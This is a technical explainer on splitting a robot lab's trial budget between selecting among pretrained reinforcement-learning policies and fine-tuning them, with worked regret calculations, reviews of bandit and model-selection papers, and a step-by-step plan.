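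The last step uses a cautious algorithm that keeps every model of the environment consistent with the data and picks the policy whose worst-case advantage over the reference is largest. The reference has an advantage of zero over itself, so with high probability the final policy is at least as good as the reference.

With only two actions, the rule is to leave the reference action only if the other's lower confidence bound is above the reference's upper bound. Suppose the reference has succeeded in 60 of 100 logged trials and the alternative in 7 of 10. At a confidence level of 95 per cent, the paper's formula gives a range of 45 to 75 per cent for the reference and 23 to 100 per cent for the alternative. If the team spends 200 new trials on the reference, the alternative's range does not change and the team cannot switch. If it spends them on the alternative and 180 succeed, the alternative's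 lower bound rises to 79 per cent and the team switches. The best policy for collecting data may therefore not be the one the team currently prefers.

Worst-case guarantees rarely help in choosing a collection policy. Huang and colleagues prove that the guaranteed improvement is usually close to zero for every choice, because the log is usually consistent with an environment where the reference is already the best policy. They suggest leaving such environments out when planning the trials, but keeping the cautious worst-case rule for the final training. The team then accepts that an improvement may not happen, in return for a larger one if it does. Huang and colleagues have so far tested this only on simple, single-state problems.

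### Safeguards for a fine-tuning run

The lab should keep the original policy and its test results as a fallback. In Nakamoto and colleagues' table, 15 of the 69 combinations of method and task ended below their starting score. CQL, for example, fell from 55 to 13 on a task where a robot hand turns a pen. Returning the original policy would have avoided all 15 losses. The HiP3 researchers also recommend a fallback and suggest delaying aggressive updates at the start.

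Saving every checkpoint uses only disk space. The lab should save the critic and the stored transitions along with the policy, so it can resume training from an earlier point if a later round goes wrong.

A rule that stops training at the first bad score would end many runs during the initial drop. The HiP3 runs all recovered within 38,000 steps, so the lab could wait for about 40,000 training steps, or four rounds of ten full walks. It could then average the 20 tests from the third and fourth rounds and stop if that average is more than 10 points below the average of 20 tests of the original policy. If the policy has fully recovered, this rule stops it by mistake about 15 per cent of the time. If it is still 25 points worse, the rule stops it about 94 per cent of the time. The lab won't act on scores from the first two rounds, so it could use those 20 test trials for training instead and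 test the checkpoints later if needed.

The lab can check for some warning signs without running trials by computing the critic's TD error on the old log after every round, even if it no longer trains on that log. In an example from Li and colleagues' inferior regime, this error rose above 1,000 in the first 100,000 steps and the critic's estimates diverged. In the superior regime, the error peaked near 100 and the estimates did not diverge. If the error keeps climbing, the lab can go back to an earlier checkpoint and mix the old data into the training batches.

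When fine-tuning ends, the lab should compare the checkpoints rather than install the latest by default. The one with the highest score may not be the best, because the winner's curse applies to checkpoints as it does to candidates. Averaging each score with those from the rounds before and after reduces the noise, since neighbouring checkpoints usually behave alike. The lab can then run fresh trials of the two or three leading checkpoints and the original policy, and install whichever does best.

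## Dividing one budget between choosing and fine-tuning

The lab's budget has to cover both choosing among its 16 policies and fine-tuning, so after every round it must decide whether to keep training the same policy or switch to another. Bozkurt and colleagues treated choosing and fine-tuning as a single problem in their May 2026 paper and changed the method in their July follow-up. They know of no earlier work on the combined problem.

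The lab has *N* rounds. In each one it picks a lineage, trains that lineage's latest policy on new trials and tests the result. At the end it installs the policy with the highest score from any round of any lineage. If lineage *i* received $n_i$ rounds, the best policy the lab has produced is worth

$$\max_{i}\;\max_{0\le j\le n_i} v_j^i, \qquad \text{where}\quad \sum_i n_i \le N .$$

The ceiling in total regret is the same maximum, computed with $n_i = N$ for every lineage. Sixteen rounds can be split evenly, with one for each of the 16 candidates, or all spent on one candidate.

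Ordinary bandit methods suit this problem poorly because they assume each option's rewards come from a fixed distribution, but a lineage changes whenever the lab trains it. *Improved Training Mechanism for Reinforcement Learning via Online Model Selection* (2025) makes this argument using five agents that all ran PPO, a common online algorithm, with learning rates from 0.01 to 0.000001. Ordinary bandit methods also look for the option with the best average, while the lab needs only one good policy.

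### Three rounds, solved by hand

The July paper illustrates the problem with a small example. The lab has three rounds and two options, and only its best result counts. A round on option 1 gives a policy worth 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise. A round on option 2 gives one worth 3 with probability 0.1, 2 with probability 0.1, and 0 otherwise. The lab knows these odds and sees each policy's value exactly.

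Dynamic programming solves this by working backwards from the last round. Let $W_n(b)$ be the expected final result with *n* rounds left and a best result so far of *b*. With no rounds left, $W_0(b) = b$. Otherwise

$$W_n(b) = \max_{\text{options}} \; \mathbb{E}\big[\,W_{n-1}(\max(b, X))\,\big],$$

where *X* is the value that the chosen option produces.

Once the lab has a 1 or a 2, option 1 cannot improve on it, so the lab always chooses option 2:

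- $W_1(1) = 0.1 \times 3 + 0.1 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 1 = 1.3$
- $W_1(2) = 0.1 \times 3 + 0.9 \times 2 = 2.1$
- $W_2(1) = 0.1 \times 3 + 0.1 \times 2.1 + 0.8 \times 1.3 = 1.55$
- $W_2(2) = 0.1 \times 3 + 0.9 \times 2.1 = 2.19$

The harder decision is what to do while the lab has nothing. If *p* = 0.9, option 1 is worth 0.9 in the last round and option 2 is worth 0.5. With two rounds left, option 1 is worth 0.9 × 1.3 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 1.26, and option 2 is worth 0.1 × 3 + 0.1 × 2.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.23. With three left, option 1 is worth 0.9 × 1.55 + 0.1 × 1.26 = 1.521, and option 2 is worth 0.1 × 3 + 0.1 × 2.19 + 0.8 × 1.26 = 1.527. The table gives the results for three values of *p*, with option 1 first in each cell.

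| Rounds left, nothing won yet | *p* = 0.6 | *p* = 0.9 | *p* = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | **1.338** / 1.335 | 1.521 / **1.527** | 1.548 / **1.561** |
| Two | **1.02** / 0.99 | **1.26** / 1.23 | 1.297 / **1.302** |
| One | **0.6** / 0.5 | **0.9** / 0.5 | **0.99** / 0.5 |
| Best plan | 1, 1, 1 | 2, 1, 1 | 2, 2, 1 |

As option 1 becomes safer, the lab should use it later. At *p* = 0.99, the lab can try option 2 twice first, because a last round on option 1 will almost certainly still produce a 1.

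The best choice therefore depends on how many rounds remain and on the best result so far. Ignoring the best result so far does much more harm than getting the order wrong. If the lab stayed with option 1 at *p* = 0.99 because of its higher average, it would end with about 1.00 instead of 1.56, while the wrong first move lowers the final result by only about 0.01.

Unlike real fine-tuning, the example has independent rounds, so its options need no time to improve. A robot policy that the lab saves for the last round gets only one round of training.

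### Options that improve with use

Mussi, Montenegro and colleagues (2023), in *Best Arm Identification for Stochastic Rising Bandits*, study options that improve with use. They write $\mu_i(n)$ for the expected score of option *i* after *n* rounds spent on it, and assume that scores never fall and that the gains shrink from one round to the next. The best option is the one that would score highest with the whole budget. They measure regret as the gap between that score and the recommended option's score after the rounds it received. When scores never fall, this is the lab's total regret.

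When a lineage's gains shrink over time, its current rate of improvement sets a ceiling on its final score. Suppose one lineage has risen by 3 points a round to reach 50, and ten rounds remain. It can't finish above 50 + 10 × 3 = 80. If another lineage has levelled off at 70, the lab has a reason to keep training the first. The lab can safely drop the first lineage once its ceiling falls below 70.

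Mussi and colleagues build two methods for this setting. R-UCBE extends each option's recent trend in a straight line to the end of the budget, adds a bonus for noise and trains the option with the highest total. R-SR is a version of successive rejects that scores each option only by its most recent results. In a simulation with five options, the best option changed at a budget of 185 rounds. R-UCBE consistently identified the best option soon after that, while R-SR needed more than 1,000 rounds. But R-UCBE had higher regret because it used so many rounds on the other options that the best one was undertrained. The lab would likewise gain little from identifying the right lineage late in the budget.

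The theory also sets a minimum budget, even if every test is exact. When the gain at round *n* shrinks like 1/*n*², every method has some pool on which it does no better than a random guess unless the budget is at least

$$\sum_{i \ne i^*} \frac{1}{8\,\Delta_i}$$

rounds, where $\Delta_i$ is how far option *i* finishes behind the best option $i^*$ on a scale from 0 to 1. If 15 rivals each finish 0.05 behind, the sum is 15 × 2.5 = 37.5 rounds. The lab has 16.

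Fine-tuning often breaks both assumptions, since a policy can get worse first and then improve faster and faster. Mussi and colleagues show the problem that arises when gains need not shrink. Suppose option A always scores 75, while option B scores 50 until the last round of the budget, when it may or may not jump to 100. The lab can find out whether B jumps only by spending the whole budget on it. With the noise level in their proof, any method chooses wrongly at least 22 per cent of the time in one of the two cases, and a larger budget does not help.

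*Algorithm Design and Stronger Guarantees for the Improving Multi-Armed Bandits Problem* (Blum, Garicano and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar hard case, although it counts the total reward over all rounds. Most of the *k* options level off after a fraction 1/√*k* of the budget, and one keeps rising. With 16 candidates, the lab has to spend a quarter of its budget on a candidate to tell which kind it is, so it can examine at most four. The problem is easier if lineages make most of their gains early.

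They propose a rule that suits such lineages. The lab guesses the best final score *m* and keeps training a lineage for as long as its score after *t* of *T* rounds is at least $m(t/T)^\alpha$. When the score falls below that threshold, the lab drops the lineage and picks another at random. With *m* = 90 and *T* = 16, a lineage needs a score of at least 22.5 after four rounds if α = 1, and 45 if α = 0.5. With a smaller α, the lab drops bad lineages sooner but risks dropping a slow starter.

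Rezaei Balef, Vernade and Eggensperger address the other difference from ordinary bandits, that only the best result counts. Their *Put CASH on Bandits* (2025) is about choosing a type of machine-learning model while tuning its settings. Their method, MaxUCB, picks the option with the largest value of

$$\text{best result so far} + \left(\frac{\alpha \ln t}{n_i}\right)^2 ,$$

where *t* counts all rounds and $n_i$ counts the rounds spent on option *i*. MaxUCB assumes that the ranking of the good options stays the same over time, which it need not do in fine-tuning. It also uses the best result at face value, so noisy robot trials would expose it to the winner's curse.

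### Successive halving on learning curves

The simplest way to combine choosing with training is to train every candidate a little, drop the worse half and repeat. *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization* (2015) showed that sequential halving, a method for comparing fixed policies, also works for models still in training. This version is usually called successive halving.

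With 320 trials, the lab would follow the same schedule as for fixed policies but use part of each candidate's trials for training. Each of the two finalists would get 75 trials in total, less than a quarter of the budget.

Successive halving also relies on the current leaders staying ahead, so it drops slow starters. *LCDB 1.1* (2025), a database of learning curves, tests it on two groups of learning algorithms. Successive halving had clearly higher regret in the group whose curves often crossed.

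One remedy is to rank candidates by a forecast of their final score. In *Successive Halving with Learning Curve Prediction via Latent Kronecker Gaussian Processes*, Lin, Mayoraz and colleagues (2025) tested this by simulating successive halving on sets of 256 learning curves from models that predict clicks on advertisements. They forecast the unfinished curves with a Gaussian process. The forecasts were competitive, but making them required first training 8 to 64 models to the end. Using the same computation to keep more finalists gave lower regret. With 32 or more finalists, halving on current scores found the best model in all 100 runs.

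A lab with 16 rounds can't finish even two lineages just to learn what a typical curve looks like. Both methods from Bozkurt and colleagues therefore forecast each lineage from its own scores alone. This requires no extra trials, but each forecast is based on very little data.

### The May method

The first method has six steps:

1. Estimate the value of the behaviour policy, $v_B$, from the log, and rank the candidates by off-policy evaluation.
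2. Give every candidate the same starting bound, $v_B$.
3. Pick the candidate with the highest bound. If several are tied, pick the one with the best offline rank.
4. Train it on 10,000 transitions and test the result on another 10,000.
5. Forecast the lineage's future scores and replace its bound with an optimistic value from the forecast.
6. Return to step 3 until the budget runs out, then install the policy with the highest test score.

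The forecast comes from a model that economists use for series with changing volatility, known as AR(2)-ARCH(1):

$$v_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1 v_{t-1} + \beta_2 v_{t-2} + \epsilon_t, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(\epsilon_t) = \alpha_0 + \alpha_1 \epsilon_{t-1}^2 .$$

The first equation predicts the next score from the last two. The second makes that prediction less certain when the previous one was far off. Suppose a lineage's last two scores are 50 and then 60, the fitted β's are 10, 1.2 and −0.3, and the α's are 16 and 0.5. The predicted next score is 10 + 1.2 × 60 − 0.3 × 50 = 67. If the last prediction was wrong by 10 points, the variance is 16 + 0.5 × 100 = 66, so the standard deviation is about 8 and the 95th percentile is about 80.

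The method simulates 100 possible futures up to the end of the budget, finds the 95th percentile of the scores at each future round, and uses the highest of these percentiles as the bound. It can therefore keep a lineage that looks likely to improve later, even if that lineage's next score will probably be low.

The model has five coefficients but few scores to fit them to. Each lineage starts with five invented scores, all equal to $v_B$. A budget of 160,000 transitions allows only eight rounds, so even a lineage that gets all of them has only eight real scores.

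The starting bound may matter more than the forecast. An untried candidate keeps the bound $v_B$ throughout, so the method leaves a lineage only when its optimistic forecast drops below the value of the old controller or of another lineage already in training. If the old controller is poor, almost any lineage passes this test and the method keeps training its first choice, whereas a good old controller makes it reject weak lineages quickly and move to the next ones in the offline ranking.

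This is sensible in both cases, but the method can also settle too early. Suppose the old controller is worth 40, and the first candidate scores 55 and stays there. Its bound never falls below 40, so the lab never tries another candidate worth 75. The method also tests a policy only after training it for a round, so it can't install a pretrained policy unchanged.

### The July method

The follow-up drops off-policy evaluation because Bozkurt and colleagues judge the estimates too inaccurate to start from. Instead, it first gives each of the 16 candidates one round. Rounds are also smaller, with 4,000 transitions for training and 1,000 for testing, so a budget of a million transitions allows 200 rounds. The first pass uses 8 per cent of that budget.

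The method forecasts a lineage's score by fitting a straight line to its last few scores and extending the line a few rounds ahead. The paper's default is to fit three scores and forecast three rounds ahead. If the last three scores are 40, 50 and 54, the best-fitting line rises by 7 points a round and the forecast for three rounds later is 76. The method also computes a prediction interval $\tilde s$, which is about 7.5 in this example and grows when the scores are more scattered around the line or the forecast reaches further ahead.

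An ordinary UCB rule would pick the lineage with the highest $\tilde v + c\,\tilde s$, where $\tilde v$ is the forecast, and the lab would have to choose the constant *c*. The July method avoids this choice. It finds, for each lineage, how large *c* would have to be for the bound to reach the best score so far, $v^*$, and picks the lineage that needs the smallest:

$$i^* = \arg\min_i \frac{v^* - \tilde v_i}{\tilde s_i} .$$

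Suppose lineage A has a forecast of 65 with an interval of 5, and B has a forecast of 50 with an interval of 25.

| Best score so far | A needs *c* = | B needs *c* = | Lineage to train |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | −1.0 | 0.4 | A |
| 70 | 1.0 | 0.8 | B |
| 90 | 5.0 | 1.6 | B |

The better the policy the lab already has, the more the rule favours uncertain lineages. This matches the three-round example, in which the lab should gamble once it has a 1.

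However, the rule depends only on the chance of beating the best score, not on the size of the gain. With a best score of 70, a lineage with a forecast of 71 and an interval of 0.5 needs *c* = −2, and one with a forecast of 85 and an interval of 10 needs *c* = −1.5. The rule picks the near-certain gain of 1 point over a likely gain of 15.

The rule can even fail on the paper's own example. Suppose it is given the true mean and standard deviation of each option at *p* = 0.99. After the lab has scored a 1, *c* is (1 − 0.99)/0.0995 ≈ 0.1 for option 1 and (1 − 0.5)/1.02 ≈ 0.49 for option 2. The rule therefore stays with option 1, which can never beat a 1, and ends with about 1.00, while the best plan averages 1.56. Real scores seldom have such a hard cap, but those of a walking policy near the maximum return come close to having one.

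To have enough points to fit a line at the start of the search, the method gives each lineage two invented scores equal to the value of a random policy. If that value is 0, a first-round score of 30 gives a forecast of 70, and a score of 10 gives a forecast of 23. The jump from the invented scores reflects the quality of the pretrained policy, but the line extends it as rapid improvement. For its first choice after the opening pass, the method therefore takes the lineage with the highest score instead of the highest forecast. The invented scores drop out of the window after a few rounds.

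### What the experiments found

In the May experiments, 16 candidates from each of 16 logs learned to control four simulated legged robots. The table gives averages over the 16 logs, on the same scale as before, where 100 is the ceiling for the budget.

| Plan | 160,000 transitions | 320,000 transitions |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy the top candidate from off-policy evaluation | 31.0 | 29.4 |
| Fine-tune that candidate with the whole budget | 36.7 | 55.0 |
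| Test all 16 equally and deploy the leader | 78.5 | 75.1 |
| Best pretrained candidate, known in hindsight | 79.0 | 75.3 |
| May method | 85.0 | 82.6 |

The offline pick had a total regret of 69 points at the smaller budget, made up of 79.0 − 31.0 = 48 points of selection regret and 100 − 79.0 = 21 points of unrealised improvement. Fine-tuning the offline pick recovered about 6 of the 69 points, and with twice the budget it recovered about 26 of 71. Testing removed nearly all of the selection regret but none of the unrealised improvement. The May method had a total regret of 15 points at the smaller budget and 17 at the larger.

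At the smaller budget, fine-tuning the offline pick produced a lower score than the original policy on seven of the 16 logs. If the lab had kept whichever of the two scored higher on average for each log, the overall score would have been about 41 instead of 36.7. That is still only half the score from testing every candidate.

The July experiments used 23 logs from nine simulated environments, including mazes, a pendulum and robot arms. The next table shows averages over all nine environments. For the larger budget, it also shows separate averages for the four legged robots and the five simpler tasks.

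| Plan | All, 1,000,000 | Legged robots, 1,000,000 | Simpler tasks, 1,000,000 | All, 750,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best pretrained candidate | 28.6 | 6.8 | 46.0 | 28.9 |
| Fine-tune one random candidate | 64.3 | 48.8 | 76.7 | 63.2 |
| Fine-tune all 16 equally | 63.1 | 32.1 | 87.9 | 60.8 |
| July method | 82.3 | 71.1 | 91.3 | 76.6 |

On the simpler tasks, 12 or 13 rounds for each candidate were enough, so an equal split did nearly as well as the July method. The legged robots needed long training before they improved at all. An equal split gave each candidate too few rounds, and even spending the whole budget on one random candidate worked better. The July method was useful mainly because it works on both kinds of task, and a lab often doesn't know in advance which kind it has.

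The July method's advantage over one random candidate shrank with the budget. Cutting the budget by a quarter, to 750,000 transitions, lowered the method's average on the legged robots from 71 to 61, while the random candidate's score hardly changed. At the smaller budget, the random candidate beat the method on three of the 12 legged-robot logs. That budget is still 750 full-length trials, more than twice what the lab has, so the May experiment with 320,000 transitions covers the lab's case and the July results don't.

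### The plan that neither paper tried

A cautious engineer would probably test the candidates first and then fine-tune the winner, but neither paper includes this plan. The May paper either tests policies without training them or trains an untested policy, and the July paper trains a random one.

Judging by the May numbers, it would probably do well. Testing all 16 candidates with a total of 160,000 transitions found a policy within half a point of the best, on average. A lab with 320,000 transitions could do the same and have enough left for eight rounds of fine-tuning, keeping the selected policy as a fallback.

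Much of the May method's lead over testing comes from one log. On the log of the hopper moving at random, where the pretrained policies were nearly useless, the May method scored about 60 points more than testing. On the other 15 logs, it led by an average of about 3 points at the smaller budget and 4 at the larger. But plain fine-tuning of the offline pick also did well on the hopper log, scoring 57.6 at the smaller budget, so testing and then fine-tuning would probably have closed much of that gap. By a rough calculation, this combination would have scored about 78 overall at the larger budget if fine-tuning added nothing on the other 15 logs, and it would need an average gain of about 5 points on those logs to match the May method's 82.6.

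There is also evidence against the plan. The earlier results on fine-tuning suggested that the policy that does best in a test may be the wrong one to train, and two 2026 studies of robot manipulation give reasons. *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) compared checkpoints with similar success rates but different scores on pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. Suppose one policy always succeeds from half of the starting positions and never from the rest, while another succeeds half the time from every position. Both have a success rate of 50 per cent. With ten attempts from each position, the first succeeds at least once from only half of them and the second from nearly all, so the second gives a learning algorithm successes to copy from nearly every position.

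Under the same interaction budget, checkpoints with a higher pass@k at large *k* reached higher success rates after fine-tuning. On some tasks, with a large enough budget, a much earlier checkpoint started with a lower success rate than later ones but finished with a higher one. *From Prior to Pro* (2026) found a similar reversal on two tasks. Policies trained on several people's demonstrations started out stronger than policies trained on a proficient operator's demonstrations, but were weaker after fine-tuning because their failures were more varied.

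The July method opens much like the missing plan, trying every candidate once and then training the leader. Until it is compared with a version that never switches candidates after this opening, we can't tell how much of its gains come from the forecasts and how much from trying every candidate before committing.

### Slow starters

The July paper reports that its method performs poorly on the swimming robot and the four-legged ant, where lineages improve little or not at all for a long time. The method keeps switching between lineages to find one that improves, and this can use up the whole budget. It scored 65 on the swimming robot and 54 on the ant, against 87 on the hopper.

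The selection rule makes this worse. Suppose the best score so far is 30. A lineage that scored 10, 10.5 and 10 has a flat forecast and a narrow interval, so it needs *c* ≈ 16, while one that scored 5, 20 and 8 needs only *c* ≈ 0.4. The rule treats steady low scores as strong evidence that a lineage will stay low, but for a slow starter they show only that it hasn't started improving yet.

Mussi and colleagues' example with the last-round jump shows that no method can solve this in general. Bozkurt and colleagues suggest taking risks more consistently when nothing is improving, which would mean committing to one lineage for longer, but they leave this for future work because it could make the method brittle. A lab can partly protect itself by deciding in advance how many rounds a lineage gets before its scores count against it, as it would when fine-tuning a single policy.

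### Noise, windows and an empty bound

Both papers use simulated tasks and four random seeds. The overall gaps in the July table are large compared with the variation between seeds, but the gaps in individual rows are less certain. For example, the July method averaged 71 on one walker log, with a standard deviation of 28.

The July experiments also fix the starting state of each task, so every test trial gives the same score if the simulator has no randomness of its own and the policy always chooses the same action in the same state. One test trial per round is then enough. The lab's robot never starts from exactly the same pose on the same floor, so its scores vary between trials, and a forecast from three scores magnifies that noise. With ten test trials per round, the forecast for three rounds ahead has an error of about 27 points even if the lineage isn't changing. Fitting a line to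 seven scores would reduce the error to about 11 points, but a lineage would need seven of the lab's 16 rounds to produce them.

The paper gives three as the default window size, but its table of results for other windows includes a column for three, with an average change of −5.6 points, and has no column for four. The changes for windows of five, six and seven are between −1.3 and −1.9. Most likely, the main results used a window of four. In that case, the stated default would score about 77 instead of 82, still well above the alternatives. The window of four would also have been chosen using the same tasks that the paper reports, which would make 82 slightly optimistic.

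The July paper also gives a lower bound on regret for its idealised pool of independent normal draws, with standard deviation σ:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{regret}] \;\ge\; \sigma\left(\sqrt{\frac{\ln\!\big(K(N+1)\big)}{\pi \ln 2}} - \sqrt{2\ln(N+1)}\right).$$

With 16 candidates and 16 rounds, the right-hand side is −0.78σ. The actual value for that pool is about +1σ, so the bound holds but is not useful. It becomes positive only when *K* is larger than $(N+1)^q$, with $q = 2\pi\ln 2 - 1$. The paper gives *q* as about 1.95, but it is about 3.36, so 16 rounds would require more than 13,000 candidates. The paper assumes that there are no more candidates than rounds, so the bound is always negative in its setting.

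Neither method, as written, shares transitions between lineages. All four algorithms can learn from another policy's data, so transitions from a lineage that the lab later drops could still help train the one it keeps. Trying several candidates would then waste less of the interaction budget, and the lab could test sharing without extra trials.

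## When each approach wastes the budget, with a worked plan

A sensible split of the lab's 320 trials between testing and training varies from pool to pool. The lab can work it out from how much the candidates differ, how noisy a trial is and how far the offline estimates tend to be from the truth.

### The regret left by picking the top score

Suppose the true values of *K* candidates are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation *t*, and the lab measures each value with an independent normal error of standard deviation *s*. If it picks the candidate with the top score, the expected selection regret is

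$$t\,m\left(1 - \frac{t}{\sqrt{t^2 + s^2}}\right),$$

where *m* is the expected maximum of *K* draws from a standard normal distribution. A table from the University of Washington gives *m* as 0.56 for two candidates, 1.16 for five and 1.77 for 16.

On average, the best candidate is worth *tm* more than the pool's mean. The scores are more spread out than the values, so the top score is $m\sqrt{t^2+s^2}$ above the mean. Only a share $t^2/(t^2+s^2)$ of that excess reflects higher value, and the rest is luck. The chosen candidate is therefore worth $m\,t^2/\sqrt{t^2+s^2}$ more than the mean, and subtracting this from *tm* gives the formula. Regret is zero when measurements are perfect and rises to *tm*, the same as for a random pick, when they are useless.

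Feit and Berman (2018) derived the two-candidate case in *Test & Roll* for marketers who try two emails on part of a mailing list and send the better one to everyone else.

The formula assumes that errors are equally large for every candidate and share the same bias, if any. Real pools break these assumptions. FQE's errors tend to be similar among policies trained with the same algorithm. Shared errors cancel when the lab compares those policies, so the true regret is smaller than the formula predicts for independent errors of the same size. A few policies that can't stand up raise *t* without making the good ones easier to tell apart. The result is also an average over many pools, so it is better suited to comparing plans than to predicting a particular lab's loss, which might be nothing or 20 points.

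### The lab's 320 trials

Let *t* be 15 points, the noise of a single trial be 30 points and FQE's error be 20 points. Picking a policy at random then gives a regret of 15 × 1.766 = 26.5 points. The table shows the regret after equal testing, with and without precision weighting of the FQE estimates.

| Trials per candidate | Total trials | Regret, trials only | Regret, trials and FQE |
|---|---|---|---|
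| 0 | 0 | 26.5 | 10.6 |
| 2 | 32 | 11.2 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 80 | 6.7 | 5.2 |
| 10 | 160 | 4.1 | 3.5 |
| 20 | 320 | 2.3 | 2.1 |

With FQE, the first 80 trials remove 5.4 points of regret and the other 240 remove only 3.1. The lab should therefore use those 240 trials to fine-tune the leader, rather than for testing, if it expects fine-tuning to gain more than about 3 points. Sequential halving would use the 240 trials better than equal testing does, so the break-even point is somewhat higher, but it can't exceed the 5.2 points of regret that are left. In the cases where Li and colleagues' pretrained policies were better than their logs, fine-tuning after a warm-up gained 17 points on average in 50,000 steps, well above either figure.

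The expected gain from fine-tuning should include the value of being able to go back to the original policy. Suppose fine-tuning changes performance by zero points on average, with a standard deviation of 15 points. If the lab could always keep the better of the two versions, it would gain about 6 points on average. If it has to compare them using 30 fresh trials of each, it still gains about 5.3. A risky run can therefore be worth more than further testing, as long as the lab saves the original policy and can tell when the new one is worse.

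The lab can also use the rule to decide when to stop testing. With FQE, the first round of one trial per candidate removes 1.8 points of regret, the fourth removes 0.7 and the tenth removes 0.25. If fine-tuning would gain 10 points over 240 trials at a steady rate, the 16 trials in a round would gain about 0.7 points, so after the fourth round fine-tuning gains more than further testing. Fine-tuning rarely gains at a steady rate, though. If performance drops before it improves, the lab should compare the total gains instead.

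Feit and Berman similarly argue against testing until the result is statistically significant, because missing a difference that takes many trials to detect does little harm. They also count the profit lost during the test, which suits a robot that has to work while the lab tests it. For two policies with the lab's noise and spread, their best test size is $\sqrt{N+9} - 3$ trials of each, where *N* is the total number of episodes the robot will ever run. For 1,000 episodes, that is 29 trials of each. A conventional test with an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 10-point difference needs 141 of each, however long the robot will be in use.

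### How the answer changes with the pool

The next table repeats the calculation for other pools, with FQE included except in the second row.

| Pool | Regret with no trials | After 5 trials each | After 20 trials each | Gain from the last 240 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above, *t* = 15 | 10.6 | 5.2 | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| FQE is useless and the lab ignores it | 26.5 | 6.7 | 2.3 | 4.4 |
| Nearly identical candidates, *t* = 3 | 4.5 | 3.9 | 3.0 | 0.9 |
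| Very different candidates, *t* = 40 | 7.5 | 2.6 | 0.9 | 1.7 |

If FQE carries no information, the first round of tests is essential. Trusting a bad estimate is worse than ignoring it. If FQE's real error is 60 points but the lab weights it as if it were 20, the regret after five trials of each policy is 11.0, compared with 6.7 if the lab had ignored FQE.

Long tests are of little use when the candidates are nearly identical or very different. If they are nearly identical, even a random pick loses only 5.3 points, so the lab may as well choose by FQE and start training. If they are very different, a few trials are enough to find a good one.

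The formula does not account for fine-tuning that fails. If the leader needs 300 trials to recover from its initial drop and only 240 remain, training gains nothing and testing would have been better. The lab can't know this in advance, but a failed attempt of four rounds adds only half a point to the calculated regret. The attempt uses 80 trials, and using the other 160 for tests reduces the regret to 2.6 points, compared with 2.1 if the lab had never tried fine-tuning.

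The formula also can't detect when every candidate is poor, because it compares the candidates only with each other. If the candidates average 10 points with *t* = 3 and the old controller is worth 40, 20 trials of each candidate would leave a selection regret of 3 points, but the chosen policy would still be worth almost 28 points less than the old controller.

Comparing regrets across pools of different sizes can also mislead. According to *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, *m* is 2.67 for 160 draws. If the lab tested 160 checkpoints twice each and used FQE, its regret would be 11.3 points instead of 2.1, but the chosen policy would be worth 28.8 points more than the pool's average instead of 24.4. The best of 160 is much better than the best of 16, so the lab can fall further short of the best policy and still choose a better one. This calculation overstates the benefit of keeping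 every checkpoint, since neighbouring checkpoints are nearly the same policy and 160 of them amount to far fewer independent draws.

### Signs that the budget is going to waste

| Waste | Sign | Better use of the trials |
|---|---|---|
| Testing after the ranking has stopped mattering | Another round of tests would remove less regret than the same trials would gain in training | Fine-tune the leader |
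| Testing a pool with no good policy | After five trials each, the best combined score is well below the old controller's value | Fine-tune one candidate with the old data mixed in, or keep the old controller |
| Fine-tuning the wrong candidate | The lab chose it without any trials, or it is still far below its starting score after about 40,000 training steps | Go back to the test scores and try the runner-up |
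| Fine-tuning a policy near its ceiling | It almost never falls and earns close to the maximum reward at each step | Confirm it and stop |
| Spreading training too thinly | Each lineage will get fewer training steps than a typical recovery takes | Train one or two lineages |

Fine-tuning the wrong candidate can waste the budget. In the May experiments by Bozkurt and colleagues, the offline pick on the log of mixed medium and expert walker runs scored 22.7, while another candidate already scored 100. Fine-tuning the pick for 160,000 transitions lowered its score to 6.1.

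How much training each lineage needs depends on the task. In the July experiments by Bozkurt and colleagues, splitting the budget equally among the 16 lineages gave each one enough training in the mazes but too little for the legged robots. A lab that has fine-tuned a similar robot before should use the recovery time from that run as a guide.

### The plan in order

For the lab's pool, the plan uses 80 trials for choosing, 180 for improving and 60 for confirming.

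1. Before any trial, the lab decides which return it cares about, ranks the candidates with FQE and computes the old controller's average return from the log. It replaces the candidate it trusts least with a cloned policy. It drops others only if they are unsafe or if there are too many to test.
2. It runs each of the 16 candidates five times in shuffled order and keeps every transition for later training (80 trials).
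3. It compares the FQE estimates with the trial averages to estimate FQE's bias and error, then combines the two sources.
4. It estimates *t*. If the 16 trial averages have a standard deviation of 20, trial noise accounts for a variance of 900/5 = 180, which leaves *t* = √(400 − 180) ≈ 15.
5. It applies the break-even rule. If the leader is near its ceiling, the lab spends most of the remaining trials on sequential halving among the top candidates. If the whole pool is worse than the old controller, it trains with the old data or stops. Otherwise it fine-tunes the leader.
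6. It runs the leader unchanged for 20 more trials. These give the critic data for its warm-up and give the lab a starting score that is free of the winner's curse.
7. It fine-tunes for eight rounds of 20 trials and saves every checkpoint. After the fourth round it checks whether the policy has recovered. If not, it spends the other 80 trials on testing the top four candidates 20 times each.
8. It picks one finalist from the checkpoints and the original policy, using scores averaged over neighbouring rounds.
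9. It runs the finalist and the old controller 30 times each, alternating between them, and installs the finalist if it does better (60 trials).

The estimate of *t* in step 4 is rough because it comes from only 16 averages. The true value could easily be 9 or 19, but this hardly affects the decision, because 240 more tests would remove about 3 points of regret anywhere in that range.

Step 9 can't detect small differences, because the error of the comparison is about 8 points. A finalist that is 15 points better than the old controller wins 97 per cent of the time, but one that is 5 points worse still wins 26 per cent of the time. If nothing has changed since the lab recorded the log, its thousand or so episodes give the old controller's value to within about a point. The lab can then give all 60 trials to the finalist, which cuts the chance of installing that worse finalist to about 10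 per cent. If switching requires extra work, such as a new safety approval, the finalist should have to win by a clear margin.

### Deployments that followed part of this order

Few cases have been published. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) finds that many papers labelled "real-world" report only simulations or backtests on historical data. In the actual deployments, reinforcement learning usually adjusts one component of an existing system, and the company first tries each new version on a small share of traffic.

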